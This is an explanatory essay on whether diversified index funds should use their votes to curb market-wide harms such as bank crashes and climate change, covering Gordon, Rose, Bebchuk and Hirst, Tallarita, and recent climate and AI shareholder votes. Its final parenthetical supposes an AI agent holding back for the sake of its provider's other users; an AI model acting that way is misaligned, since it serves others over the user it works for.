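If Rebonato and colleagues are right, a diversified owner has a lot to gain from stopping a large emitter. Suppose that unchecked warming would cost a portfolio 40% of its value, that prompt cuts would reduce the loss to 10%, and that each ton avoided contributes equally. A company responsible for 1% of the avoidable emissions would cost the portfolio 0.3% of its value. If the company makes up less than 0.3% of the portfolio, the owner would gain even by shutting it down, provided nobody else produced more as a result. If the total loss were 1%, the low end of Waidelich and colleagues' range, the owner would gain from a shutdown only if the company made up less than 0.01% of the portfolio. The estimates differ too much to settle whether owners would gain from stopping large emitters.

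The oil plan cost the producers $60 billion and prevented 4 billion tons of emissions, or $15 a ton. The clients therefore gain if each ton would have cost companies in the portfolio more than $15. The table starts from the 6% share calculated from PRI's figures, applies the other two discounts in turn, and assumes a 2% rate for the damage estimates.

| Damage per ton that companies in the portfolio bear | If a ton does $100 of damage | If a ton does $1,200 of damage |
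|---|---|---|
| They bear 6% of the harm | $6 | $72 |
| Their location halves that | $3 | $36 |
| Investors also discount at 7%, and the damage is 25 years away | $0.91 | $11 |
| The same, but the damage is 50 years away | $0.27 | $3.30 |

At $100 a ton, the clients lose money in every row. At $1,200, they gain until the third discount is applied. With damage 25 years away, they would still gain if investors used a discount rate below about 5.6%. They would also gain at 7% if the damage fell evenly enough across countries to remove the second discount, because each ton would then cost the companies about $22. So the clients can gain from a plan this cheap even after all three discounts, but only if the damage per ton is near the top of the range of estimates and much of it comes within a few decades.

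It does much less to bring the owner's preferred cut into line with society's. Suppose that the cheapest ton of emissions costs nothing to prevent, the last ton costs $300, and the cost rises in a straight line between them. If each ton does $1,200 of damage, society should prevent all emissions. Owners whose companies bear $36 of the damage from each ton would want to prevent only 12% of emissions, and those whose companies bear $11 would want to prevent less than 4%. A carbon tax of $100 a ton would lead companies to cut emissions by a third.

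## Choosing which risks to press on: the case for systematic stewardship

The calculations so far compare average gains with average losses. Investors also care how far their results might stray from the average, and Jeffrey Gordon bases his case for systematic stewardship on that concern. He argues that a diversified fund should use its votes mainly to make market-wide disasters rarer or milder, and leave improving particular companies to other investors.

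### From portfolio theory to voting

The argument has four premises.

1. Investors want the best return for the risk they bear, which is not always the highest return.
2. Diversification has already removed idiosyncratic risk, so nearly all the risk left in an index fund is systematic.
3. Making one company more profitable does little for such a fund.
4. Owners can lower systematic risk by influencing what companies do.

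If all four hold, an index fund that can afford only a little stewardship should spend it on systematic risk.

The claim about single companies is the easiest to dispute. Gordon's example is Burger King, which would probably win most of its new customers from McDonald's if it ran its restaurants better. An index fund owns shares in both chains, so it would gain on one and lose on the other. He thinks the same is true of much larger companies. If a fund owned 5% of Apple, then worth nearly $3 trillion, and raised Apple's value by 5%, its stake would gain about $7.5 billion. But most of that would come at the expense of companies like Google and Microsoft, whose shares the fund also owns.

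Diversification alone doesn't prove this, because it cancels out luck but not real improvements. If a drug company cures a disease that nobody could treat before, its owners get richer, and no competitor has to get poorer. So the premise holds only to the extent that companies gain at one another's expense. Gordon allows for exceptions, but thinks activist hedge funds, which buy large stakes in a few companies and campaign for changes, are better placed than index funds to find them.

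The last premise departs from ordinary financial theory, which usually takes the risk of the whole market as given. Gordon points out that this risk depends partly on laws and on how companies behave, so investors may be able to change it.

### Accepting a lower average return

A fund that follows this advice might support a measure that lowers its expected profits. Suppose that in one year out of 20 a banking crash takes 40% off the value of the market, and that in every other year the market returns 10%. Limits on bank borrowing would make crashes half as frequent, but would cost the portfolio 1.5 percentage points of return in each ordinary year. A common way to weigh the two effects is:

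risk-adjusted return = expected return − (a ÷ 2) × variance

Here *a* measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and variance is volatility squared. The table uses *a* = 3, for a moderately cautious investor.

| | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Return in an ordinary year | 10% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a crash in any year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |
| Expected return | 7.5% | 7.3% |
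| Volatility | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| Risk-adjusted return | 5.7% | 6.4% |

A fund that simply added up expected profits would oppose the limits, because they cost it 0.2 points a year on average. A fund following Gordon's approach would support them. Only an investor almost indifferent to risk, with *a* below about 0.7, would prefer the market without limits.

This argument differs from Condon's about oil companies. Gordon notes that, strictly speaking, Condon's calculation shows a rise in the portfolio's expected return, not a fall in its risk. The two arguments can support the same campaign, but a fund that relies on Gordon's has to show that the campaign makes bad outcomes less likely or less severe.

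Savers also don't all gain equally. Investors earn higher returns for bearing systematic risk, so if that risk falls, share prices should rise and later returns should be lower. People who already own shares benefit from the higher prices, while a 25-year-old who has yet to buy most of hers will have to pay them, although she too will face fewer crashes.

### The bank and the activist

Of the three risks Gordon proposes as targets, financial stability risk is the best fit. From October 2007 to March 2009, the S&P 500 fell by 57%, the stock market lost nearly $8 trillion, and the American economy shrank by 4.3%. When lenders suspect that banks are insolvent, they stop lending, and companies that had nothing to do with the original losses can no longer borrow. A single company can set this off, as the investment bank Lehman Brothers did when it failed in 2008. A fund that restrains one large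 bank can therefore protect thousands of other holdings.

In Gordon's central case, an activist wants a large bank to take more risk to raise its returns, and management resists. Suppose the activist's plan would add $4 billion to the bank's value but raise the chance of another $8 trillion crash by one in 1,000. The added risk would cost shareholders across the market $8 billion on average. A fund with 5% of every company would gain $200 million on the bank and lose $400 million across the market, even before accounting for risk aversion, so it should vote with management. An activist with 2% of the bank and no other shares would gain $80 million, provided the bank survived.

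Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, compares undiversified investors such as hedge funds to option holders. They keep the gains if a gamble succeeds and can lose only their stake if it fails, so they tend to favor bigger gambles. For this reason Gordon wants index funds to be more active at banks than elsewhere. At other companies the funds can wait for activists to make useful proposals, but at a bank the activist's proposal may itself be dangerous.

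In this example the fund breaks even when the plan raises the chance of a crash by one in 2,000, and nobody can estimate one bank's effect that precisely. But a fund can see whether a plan involves more borrowing against the same assets, which clearly makes failure more likely. Managers sometimes favor risk too. Before 2007, many banks paid their executives largely in stock options, which rewarded risk-taking, so a fund following Gordon's advice would have had to oppose some managers as well as some activists.

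### Climate and social stability

Climate change would clearly damage the whole economy, but it fits the theory less well. Gordon cites an estimate that each degree of warming costs 1.2% of GDP, so 4°C would cost 4.8%, more than the recession of 2007 to 2009. But the recession's losses came within two years. If warming took 80 years to reduce output by 4.8%, annual growth would be about 0.06 percentage points lower, and investors would see slightly poorer returns rather than a crash.

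His stronger argument is that the damage may be sudden, because ocean currents and ice sheets could pass tipping points. Climate change therefore qualifies to the extent that such disasters are plausible or the damage is as large as the newer estimates suggest.

No single company can cause or prevent a climate disaster, so the case for pressing any one of them is weaker than the case for pressing a bank. Gordon answers that a fund can apply the same policy to a whole industry. He adds that when managers see a competitor lose a shareholder vote, they often change course before facing one themselves. This helps with other listed companies, but not with state-owned oil producers that increase output when listed ones cut back.

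Social stability is the third and most tentative candidate. Diversified investors want each company to stick to one line of business, because they can spread their money across industries themselves. A single-business company has no other division to support it in a bad year, so it cuts jobs sooner and fails more often. Executives receive shares that compensate them for the extra risk, but employees usually get nothing. Gordon fears that employees' anger could eventually produce laws or upheavals that lower the value of the entire portfolio. On this view, a fund might back managers who refuse to lay off workers when profits fall.

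Almost every link in that chain is uncertain. A fund would have to judge which layoffs bring a backlash closer, and by how much. Preventing a backlash could also set investors against the rest of society. Gordon says that lowering systematic risk involves no such conflict, because the portfolio suffers only when the economy does. But a backlash might raise wages or corporate taxes, making shareholders poorer and other people richer without harming the economy. A fund that worked to prevent this would be protecting shareholders from a transfer of income. Gordon's argument would therefore cover civil unrest but might not cover a higher minimum wage. He has argued elsewhere that social insurance would protect workers better than changes in how companies are run.

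### Harms that do not qualify

Gordon's approach covers fewer harms than portfolio primacy does and leaves out many worthwhile causes. In the river example, the chemical plant's waste costs the fund money, so treating it meets the gain condition, but the filter bills of a brewery and a bottler do not move the stock market.

Systematic stewardship also leaves out campaigns that rest on an ethical belief, such as the belief that companies should never impose costs on others or should obey a law before it takes effect. Education and infrastructure can raise returns across the portfolio, but governments mostly decide how much to spend on them. Gordon does defend efforts to put more women on boards, but his reason is that companies with a wider choice of talented people should perform better on average. A fund can still pursue such causes, but it cannot justify them as ways to reduce systematic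 risk.

Even when a risk qualifies, the fund will push for too little action because it doesn't bear all of the harm. The S&P 500 reached new highs after the financial crisis, but many people who lost their jobs never got their careers back. Gordon accepts that systematic stewardship cannot replace government action.

### Voting instead of selling

Gordon thinks a diversified investor should usually respond to climate change by keeping its shares in fossil fuel companies and voting them, rather than selling them as some investors do. Suppose oil companies make up 4% of a fund, and a climate disaster makes them worthless and takes 20% off the value of everything else. A fund that had kept its oil shares would lose about 23%, and one that had sold them would lose 20%. Selling avoids only a small part of the loss, and it gives the votes to a buyer who may care less about emissions.

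Selling makes sense for such a fund only if it is more likely than voting to reduce the risk. Supporters of selling often hope the gesture will help bring about new laws. Gordon thinks shareholder pressure can also change politics, because an oil company that has had to cut back has a reason to want the same limits on its competitors.

The same reasoning applies when a company sells its dirtiest operations. After BP sold its Alaskan oil business to a private company, the business's emissions rose. Such a sale improves BP's own figures, but a diversified fund still bears the climate damage and loses its influence over the wells. Gordon would therefore let index funds support managers who resist an activist's demand for such a sale.

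### What disclosure can do

Coffee gives two reasons why large diversified investors, and not only social activists, have pushed companies to publish environmental and social information. First, this information overlaps heavily with systematic risk, the risk that matters most to these investors. Second, they own large stakes in most companies, so they can act together on what they learn.

He distinguishes portfolio primacy from the view that boards should balance shareholders' interests against those of workers and other groups. He expects diversified investors to clash with people who own shares only in a company that loses.

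Gordon thinks disclosure can lower systematic risk partly through share prices. If investors can see how badly a climate disaster would hurt a company, they will pay less for its shares, and its managers will try to make it less vulnerable. But share prices give managers a much weaker reason to reduce the company's contribution to the danger, which can differ greatly from its vulnerability. A cement maker on high ground may emit a lot but have little to fear from floods, so its share price need not fall unless investors expect a carbon tax or a lawsuit.

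The limits of systematic risk are also hard to define. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, quotes Coffee's suggestion that even disclosures about racial diversity relate to systematic risk in the long run, because a corporate system that excludes people may come under political attack. By that reasoning, almost any serious grievance would count as a systematic risk, and Rose worries that securities regulators could use the argument to demand nearly anything.

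### When stewardship pays

Rose asks when an investor who cares only about money would want an index fund to put the portfolio ahead of individual companies. She sets two conditions. A campaign to curb a harm must raise the portfolio's risk-adjusted value by more than the campaign costs. It must also do better than other ways of curbing that harm, unless it adds something to them. She gives four reasons to doubt that most campaigns would meet the first condition.

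One is that company managers need discipline. Investors tie executives' pay to the share price because executives might otherwise be lazy or enrich themselves. If a fund loosened that tie in the hope that executives would look after the whole portfolio, they might serve their own interests instead. Vague requests from investors don't constrain them either. In 2018 BlackRock began asking companies to state their purpose, but Coca-Cola's, "to refresh the world and make a difference", is too broad to rule out much.

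The best reply is to make narrow demands that outsiders can check, such as paying bank executives in restricted shares instead of options, which Rose herself mentions. Such demands carry a legal risk. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock warn that directors who sacrifice their own company's value may be breaching their duties, though Gordon disputes this.

Rose also worries that a fund manager may profit from a campaign that hurts the fund. In her example, a campaign lowers the portfolio's value by 1% but attracts 2% more money to manage, so the manager's fees rise while the savers lose. Gordon replies that fees also depend on the value of the assets, so a crash that hurts savers hurts the manager too. This gives managers a reason to prevent crashes, but it doesn't rule out campaigns that mainly serve as advertising.

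Rose also doubts that funds know enough. A government can tax pollution if it can estimate the damage, and then leave each company to find the cheapest response. A fund can't levy taxes, so it must either tell companies what to do, which requires knowing their costs as well, or make them publish information. It could try to imitate a tax by deducting the cost of emissions when it sets executives' bonuses, but it would have to calculate how much each company's emissions reduce the value of the rest of the portfolio.

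A fund can reply that it needs only good evidence that a particular proposal does more good than harm, not the best possible rule. This reply works well in the bank case, where a vote is taking place anyway and uncertainty is no reason to favor the activist. It works less well for cuts in oil production, where plausible changes in the assumptions turned the clients' gain into a loss.

Finally, buyers and competitors may undo what the fund achieves. When a company gives up profit to reduce harm, somebody can buy it and reverse the policy, or a competitor outside the portfolio can take its customers. The fund then bears the cost of the restraint and still suffers the harm. A fund can reduce this problem by making the same demand of a whole industry, and a campaign can still be profitable if competitors replace only part of the harm. So before starting a campaign, the fund has to estimate how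 much of the harm they will replace.

Even a campaign that passes all these tests has to be compared with a change in the law. Laws can cover private companies as well as listed ones, and managers who obey them don't risk breaching their duties to shareholders. Rose argues that if a measure would clearly benefit the portfolio, governments should be able to adopt it, and if the benefit is unclear, investors shouldn't trust a fund manager to impose it. She concludes that investors would generally reject direct orders to companies, but might support demands for disclosure if the subject clearly affects the portfolio and the information is likely to move customers, other investors or lawmakers to act.

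The weak point is the assumption that governments adopt clearly beneficial laws, since companies that would lose from such a law may spend heavily to block it. Rose recognizes this and raises the possibility that index funds could stop their companies from spending money to fight such laws, although she is unsure that investors would want this. Stopping that spending may be the most useful thing a fund can do about climate change, because the fund doesn't have to work out the right level of emissions for each company. Rose's objections are strongest against a fund that sets production targets and weakest against one that votes to keep a large bank from taking more risk.

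### Deciding whether a risk qualifies

A fund could turn these arguments into a procedure for new cases. Suppose, for example, that an activist wants a listed clearing house to shrink its reserve, which would add $1 billion to the company's value. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial trade and pays from its reserve if one side fails.

1. Trace the damage. It should reach most companies by harming the economy, not by moving money between competitors or from shareholders to workers. If the reserve ran out, banks would go unpaid and cut their lending, so this risk passes.

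2. Check that companies in the portfolio can lower the risk, after allowing for how others respond. Here one company can. If traders might move to a competitor with an even smaller reserve, the fund should make the same demand of both.

3. Calculate the break-even point. If a failure would cost the stock market $4 trillion, the fund loses on average once the plan raises the chance of failure by more than one in 4,000, and a cautious investor would object sooner. If credible estimates fall on both sides of that figure, the fund should first press the company to publish tests of how large a default its reserve could cover.

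4. Make a demand that outsiders can check. They can see whether a reserve stays above a stated amount, but not whether a company is "acting responsibly".

5. Look for other motives. If the fund manager would gain publicity or political favor from the campaign, investors should want stronger evidence that it helps them. A vote on a clearing house's reserve is unlikely to attract many new customers.

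6. Compare the campaign with a law. If regulators could realistically set a minimum reserve for every clearing house, the fund should support that, and vote against the activist in the meantime.

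## Checking whether index fund managers have the votes and the motive

To get a company to agree to a worthwhile demand, a fund needs enough votes to worry the company's managers, and the firm that runs the fund needs a reason to use those votes.

### Companies that index funds cannot outvote

Many of the largest emitters have an owner with enough votes to ignore the other shareholders. Tallarita examined the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in the FTSE Global All Cap Index, which covers more than 9,000 companies in 48 countries. He recorded the stake that insiders, such as founding families and governments, held in each company in June 2022.

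| Where the companies are based | Market value ($bn) | No insider above 5% | Insider with 5% to 20% | Insider above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 2,553 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| United States | 1,970 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| China | 494 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Canada | 486 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| European Union | 363 | 7% | 43% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 349 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| India | 319 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
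| Rest of the world | 980 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| All 253 companies | 7,514 | 33% | 6% | 61% |

Companies with an insider holding more than 5% make up two-thirds of the group's market value. Outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, companies with an insider holding more than 20% make up 94% of the value. Saudi Aramco, which the Saudi state owns almost entirely, greatly affects the totals. Without the Middle East, about half of the remaining value is in companies with no insider above 5%, nearly all of them American, Canadian or British.

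An insider doesn't need a majority to make a campaign very hard to win. Suppose the Big Three hold a quarter of the votes that the insider doesn't hold, and every shareholder votes. With no insider, the Big Three win if a third of the other shareholders' votes join theirs. Against an insider with 20% of the votes they need half of the others, and against one with 40% they need 78%.

Insiders, like the cement maker's founder, often have much of their wealth in one company. Institutional investors sometimes press such companies, but Tallarita doubts this achieves much, and BlackRock has acknowledged facing significant hurdles at controlled companies in Asia.

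Other emitters have no shares that a fund could buy. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel, to the companies that produce fossil fuels and cement. State-owned companies accounted for more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from these sources in 2024, and investor-owned companies for 23.7%. The ten largest emitters were all state-owned. The five largest investor-owned producers (ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips) accounted for 5.5%. Most investor-owned companies cut their emissions that year, while most state-owned companies increased theirs.

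Some state-owned companies, including Saudi Aramco and Coal India, sell shares on a stock exchange. An index fund can own a small stake in them, but it cannot outvote the government. The National Iranian Oil Company has no public shareholders.

These figures somewhat understate what funds could do, because funds can also press the companies that burn the fuel. If a listed Japanese power company closes a coal plant, a state-owned mine abroad may lose a customer. But the coal then becomes slightly cheaper for other buyers, who will burn some of it anyway.

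### How much of a gain the manager keeps

Even where index funds have enough votes, a campaign that would make savers richer may do little for the firm that manages their money. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers therefore spend too little on stewardship and defer too much to company executives.

Suppose a manager's campaign adds $1 million to the value of its clients' shares. The manager now collects its yearly fee on an extra $1 million. Vanguard charged 0.09% on average in 2019, which comes to $900 a year. If the gain lasts forever and the manager discounts future income at 10%, as Bebchuk and Hirst assume in their own example, that income is worth $9,000 today. In general:

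manager's share of a gain = yearly fee rate ÷ discount rate

The table applies this to the bank vote from the case for systematic stewardship, where a fund that owned 5% of every company was $200 million better off if the activist lost.

| Manager | Average fee, 2019 | Share of the gain it keeps | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0.09% | 0.9% | $1.8 million |
| State Street | 0.17% | 1.7% | $3.4 million |
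| BlackRock | 0.30% | 3.0% | $6.0 million |

Savers would want the manager to spend up to $200 million if that were what it took to win. At Vanguard's fee rate, the manager would stop at $1.8 million. (Vanguard's own funds own it, and it aims to make no profit, but Bebchuk and Hirst assume that its leaders still want it to grow.)

Competition doesn't close this gap. If Vanguard pays for a campaign that lifts the S&P 500, every other fund that tracks the index rises by the same amount, so Vanguard can't use the gain to attract its rivals' customers. If it raised its fees to cover the cost, its funds would return less than theirs. Some defenders of index funds reply that the funds also compete with stock pickers, who look less impressive when the whole market does well. Bebchuk and Hirst answer that stock pickers own many of the same companies, and those who hold proportionally more of the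 improved ones than the index will outperform it.

Managers did spend little on stewardship. In 2019 BlackRock had 45 stewardship staff for about 11,200 companies, Vanguard had 21 for about 13,200, and State Street had 12 for about 12,200. If each person worked 250 days a year, BlackRock could give the average company one working day a year and State Street about two hours. Assuming a cost of $300,000 per person, Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that each manager spent less than 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship.

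The usual reply is that a tiny share of an enormous gain is worth having. In June 2019 Vanguard held at least $1 billion of shares in each of 520 S&P 500 companies (counting each share class separately), and a single voting policy can cover thousands of firms. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that this gives the Big Three a reason to do some stewardship, but less than savers would want.

The reply is most convincing for harms that affect the whole portfolio. In the oil example, the clients gained $1.4 billion under the starting assumptions. At BlackRock's fee rate, the manager's share would be $42 million, about three times its estimated stewardship budget for the year. Low fees alone therefore wouldn't stop a manager that trusted those assumptions from acting, but they are a bigger obstacle to the research it would need to trust them.

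### Clients who might leave

Low fees can't explain why a manager would vote with executives against its clients' interests, because voting costs almost nothing. Bebchuk and Hirst's explanation is that executives can take business away from the manager. American employers choose which firms run their workers' 401(k) retirement plans, and in 2017 these plans supplied 14% to 20% of the money each of the Big Three managed for American clients.

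Suppose the bank's executives favor the activist's risky plan, and a manager that votes against it loses the bank's retirement business, $200 million in assets. The manager gives up its fee on that $200 million, which is exactly what it gained by protecting its other clients. Because the same fee rate applies to both amounts, the manager profits, ignoring campaign costs, only if it adds more to its clients' wealth than it loses in departing assets, and large employers' plans can hold billions of dollars.

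Bebchuk and Hirst cite evidence that these ties affect votes. One study found that fund managers were more likely to side with executives in close votes at companies that were also their clients. Another found that fund managers didn't favor clients, but that those with more corporate business voted with executives more often at all companies. Bebchuk and Hirst think the second pattern matters more. Fund managers have separated the staff who vote from the staff who sell, but this doesn't help if their general voting policy is already lenient.

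Clients can also push the other way. In early 2025 the People's Pension, a large British scheme, moved £28 billion from State Street to two other managers, giving responsible investment as a reason. By the same arithmetic, if a manager charges all its clients the same rate, losing a client that size reduces its fees as much as a £28 billion fall in the value of its remaining clients' money. Client demand may therefore be a stronger motive for climate stewardship than the portfolio's own gain. But most clients can't check thousands of votes, so their demand rewards a manager for looking like a good steward.

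Bebchuk and Hirst give particular weight to a third pressure, fear of political backlash. In the 1980s, American executives threatened by hostile takeovers helped persuade most states to pass laws that made takeovers harder. The Big Three have a very profitable position to protect, and the more openly they use their power, the more likely lawmakers are to limit it.

### Emissions at companies the Big Three own

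Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021) found that companies emitted less after the Big Three came to own more of them. Their paper, *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world*, is the best-known test of whether this ownership changes anything. The same four economists explain how they reached this result in the working-paper version, listed as Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020).

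The economists first collected lists of the companies that each manager had met or called. BlackRock listed 1,458 for the year to June 2019, State Street 686 for 2018, and Vanguard 356 for the second half of 2018. These were between 3% and 9% of the companies in each manager's portfolio. Companies with high emissions were more likely to be on the lists, even after the economists allowed for company size. The link disappeared when the economists looked only at meetings about other subjects, which suggests that managers chose some companies because of their emissions.

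The economists then compared emissions with the Big Three's ownership in the previous year, using data on companies in 24 countries from 2005 to 2018. Their method compares each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between, say, a steelmaker and a bank don't affect the result. Among members of the MSCI World Index, which covers large companies in developed countries, the Big Three's average stake was 4.8%. When their stake was about four percentage points higher, emissions were about 2% lower. The link was stronger in later years, as the managers made more public commitments on the environment.

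The economists tested whether the Big Three had simply come to own more of companies that were getting cleaner anyway. They used two American indexes, the Russell 1000 for the largest companies and the Russell 2000 for the next largest. A company near the boundary lands in one or the other partly by chance, and landing in the Russell 2000 tends to raise the Big Three's stake. Emissions fell after ownership rose in this way. This is better evidence of causation than the main comparison, but it comes only from American companies near the boundary.

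It is less clear that the meetings caused the fall in emissions. The lists of meetings begin in 2018, when the emissions data end, so the economists couldn't check whether a company cut its emissions after a particular meeting. Some companies may also have cut their own emissions by selling dirty operations, as BP did in Alaska.

The study doesn't show that any company gave up profit for the sake of its investors' wider portfolios. The economists point out that companies can cut emissions with fairly cheap changes, such as better logistics and more efficient lighting, and that some of these save money. An ordinary shareholder would welcome them too. So the result is good evidence that large index investors can bring about small improvements, but weak evidence for portfolio primacy, which predicts that they will also demand costly ones.

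### Exxon and the retreat after 2021

The Big Three's votes can influence a company, but the effect can be narrow. In 2017 BlackRock voted against two Exxon directors because the company didn't let board members discuss climate strategy with shareholders. Exxon then changed that policy and reconsidered its opposition to disclosing climate risks.

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of Exxon, won three of the twelve seats on Exxon's board. The Big Three all voted for some of its candidates. But Engine No. 1 had argued that Exxon was earning poor returns and was unprepared for a fall in oil demand, so an investor who owned only Exxon shares could have voted the same way.

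The new directors changed some of Exxon's targets but not its main business. The company later adopted a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the fuel its customers burn. It also bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, in a deal worth about $60 billion. The purchase moved existing wells from one owner to another, so it didn't in itself add to the world's emissions, but it did expand Exxon's oil business. InfluenceMap ranks Exxon as the largest investor-owned emitter in 2024.

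That vote came near the high point of the Big Three's support for such campaigns. BlackRock backed 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021, about 4% in the year to June 2024, and less than 2% the following year. (A shareholder proposal is a request that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting, usually non-binding in the United States.) Vanguard backed none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered in the United States in 2024.

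BlackRock said that many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did. This is probably part of the reason, because from late 2021 American regulators let more detailed proposals reach a vote. But the managers also faced heavy political pressure, the backlash that Bebchuk and Hirst had expected them to fear. Some Republican-led states withdrew money from BlackRock, and Texas and other states sued the Big Three over coal. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, an alliance of managers with climate goals, in December 2022. State Street quit Climate Action 100+, a group that presses large emitters, in early 2024. BlackRock left the Net Zero alliance in January 2025, and the alliance suspended its work within days.

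American rules on large shareholdings also became stricter about investors' engagement with companies. An investor with more than 5% of a company must file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Passive investors can file a short form, but those who seek to influence control of the company must file a long one, with far more detail and frequent updates. The long form would be very expensive for a manager that trades every day for hundreds of funds. In 2019 BlackRock held at least 5% of 2,330 companies and Vanguard held at least 5% of 2,004.

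In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor might lose the right to use the short form if it pressed executives, for example by making its support for directors depend on whether the company adopted a policy. BlackRock and Vanguard paused their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance, then resumed them. A manager can still explain its views and vote as it likes, but it risks losing that right if it makes a narrow demand, such as telling a bank's directors that it will not vote for them unless the bank limits its borrowing.

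### Votes on AI at founder-controlled companies

AI is a newer test of portfolio primacy, because a diversified investor owns the large technology companies that build AI systems and nearly every company those systems could harm. But at some of the companies building AI, the founders have enough votes to outvote the other shareholders.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns special shares with ten votes each and controls about 61% of the company's votes. In May 2026, all ten shareholder proposals at its annual meeting failed, according to UAO Research (2026), a publication for universal owners that drew on press reports. The AI governance proposal with the most support got about 27% of the votes. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it and everyone else voted, about 69% of the other votes were in favor.

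The pattern at Alphabet, Google's parent company, is similar. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes. In 2025 shareholders asked Alphabet to assess how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Makinde and Lee report in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal won 37.7% of independent votes but only 14.3% of the total. They work for SHARE, the Canadian investor group that filed the proposal.

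Investors have more room at companies where no founder controls the vote, but they haven't won there either.

| Company and year | Subject of the proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on how it uses AI | 43.3% |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on how it uses AI | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on misinformation from its AI | 21% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Climate goals and new data centers | 20% |
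| IBM, 2026 | Bias in AI | 2.4% |

Proposals at Netflix and Apple won much more support two years before the 27% vote at Meta, although UAO Research describes the Meta vote as the high point of a rising trend. The results depend heavily on what a proposal asks for. Most of these proposals asked only for a report, so even a majority wouldn't have required the company to change what it builds or releases. No vote in the table tested whether investors would accept lower profits at an AI company to protect the rest of their portfolio.

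The largest American asset managers have said little about what they want from companies on AI. None of the 25 largest mentioned AI in its voting policy, and neither did any of the 25 largest public pension funds, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). Majority Action, which campaigns for such policies and filed the Amazon proposal, attributes this partly to political scrutiny and narrow readings of managers' legal duties. The San Francisco and Vermont pension funds do have policies on AI, but they treat it as a risk to individual companies. San Francisco's fund will generally consider voting against directors only after poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders.

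Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, comes closer to portfolio primacy. Under its policy, it may vote against a director when a company's poor oversight of AI causes serious harm to society, including through misinformation, job losses and emissions from power use. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published detailed expectations for companies that use AI. It also publicly opposed the reappointment of one director at Meta's 2026 meeting. A public objection can embarrass a board even when the founder's votes decide the result, but it is unknown whether it changes how a company builds AI.

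Investors are still working out what to ask for. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. The researchers asked what investors could try to achieve, what actions they could take and what support they would need. Most participants worked on stewardship at listed companies. Interviews and roundtables can collect good ideas from people who know the work, but they can't measure whether investor pressure makes AI companies safer.

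Voting policies may soon matter more, because software will apply them. Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have said they will stop using outside advisers on how to vote and rely on their own AI systems. It warns that a system trained on past votes and each company's finances may overlook harm to the rest of the portfolio. But once a manager has written a policy on such harm, software could apply it to thousands of companies at little cost, which would ease the staffing problem that Bebchuk and Hirst described. Software would not remove the risk that clients leave, or help where founders hold most of the votes.

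## Deciding whose interests a manager or a board may serve

The law can still restrict a fund manager who has enough votes and a good motive. Fund managers and company directors are both fiduciaries, which means they must put the people they serve ahead of themselves. A manager owes a duty to the investors in each of its funds separately, and directors owe one to the company whose board they sit on. Portfolio primacy can require a manager to make some of its funds poorer, and directors to do the same to their own company.

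### One manager with many funds

In June 2022, the Big Three ran 298 mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that owned Exxon shares. Some of these funds hold the whole market and others a single industry. To find out how much the funds' interests differ, Tallarita took the twenty index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon and simulated an emissions cut that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and add $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies.

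The twenty funds own shares in 11,512 companies, 307 of them oil companies. Tallarita assumed that these companies bear all the costs and collect all the benefits, in proportion to their market value. Each oil company then loses about 16.8% of its value, and every other company gains about 1.1%. An investor who owned the whole market would gain a net $200 billion, but two of State Street's funds would fare very differently.

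| | S&P 500 fund ($bn) | Energy fund ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shares it holds | 11.3 | 25.3 |
| Other shares it holds | 399.6 | 0 |
| Loss on oil shares | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Gain on other shares | 4.5 | 0 |
| Net result | +2.6 | −4.2 |

The energy fund is about a sixteenth the size of the S&P 500 fund, but it loses more than the larger fund gains. State Street's funds in the simulation lose money overall. Vanguard's and BlackRock's gain overall, although Vanguard's energy fund loses $1.1 billion and BlackRock's loses $373 million.

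If x is the fraction of a fund invested in oil companies, the fund gains when:

(1 − x) × 1.1% > x × 16.8%

That holds only if x is below about 6%. Oil companies make up about 5% of the total value of the companies in the simulation, so a fund with even a slightly larger share in oil will lose.

Tallarita also tried a version in which the benefit grows with the square root of a company's value, because large companies can adapt to climate change more easily. A company worth 100 times as much as another then gains only ten times as much. Most of the twenty funds lose in this version, since they hold mainly very large companies. The result is therefore quite sensitive to how much large companies are assumed to benefit, but in both versions some of the manager's funds gain from the cut and others lose.

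The manager can't settle this by adding up the gains and losses. American law requires it to run each mutual fund for that fund's own investors, and not for the benefit of the manager or of another fund. People who put their savings in State Street's energy fund get no part of the $2.6 billion that the S&P 500 fund gains. Vanguard's winning funds gain more than its losing funds lose, but Vanguard couldn't simply move money across to make up the losses, because it would then be running one fund for the benefit of another. (A user whose AI agent held back for the sake of the provider's other users might make a similar complaint.)

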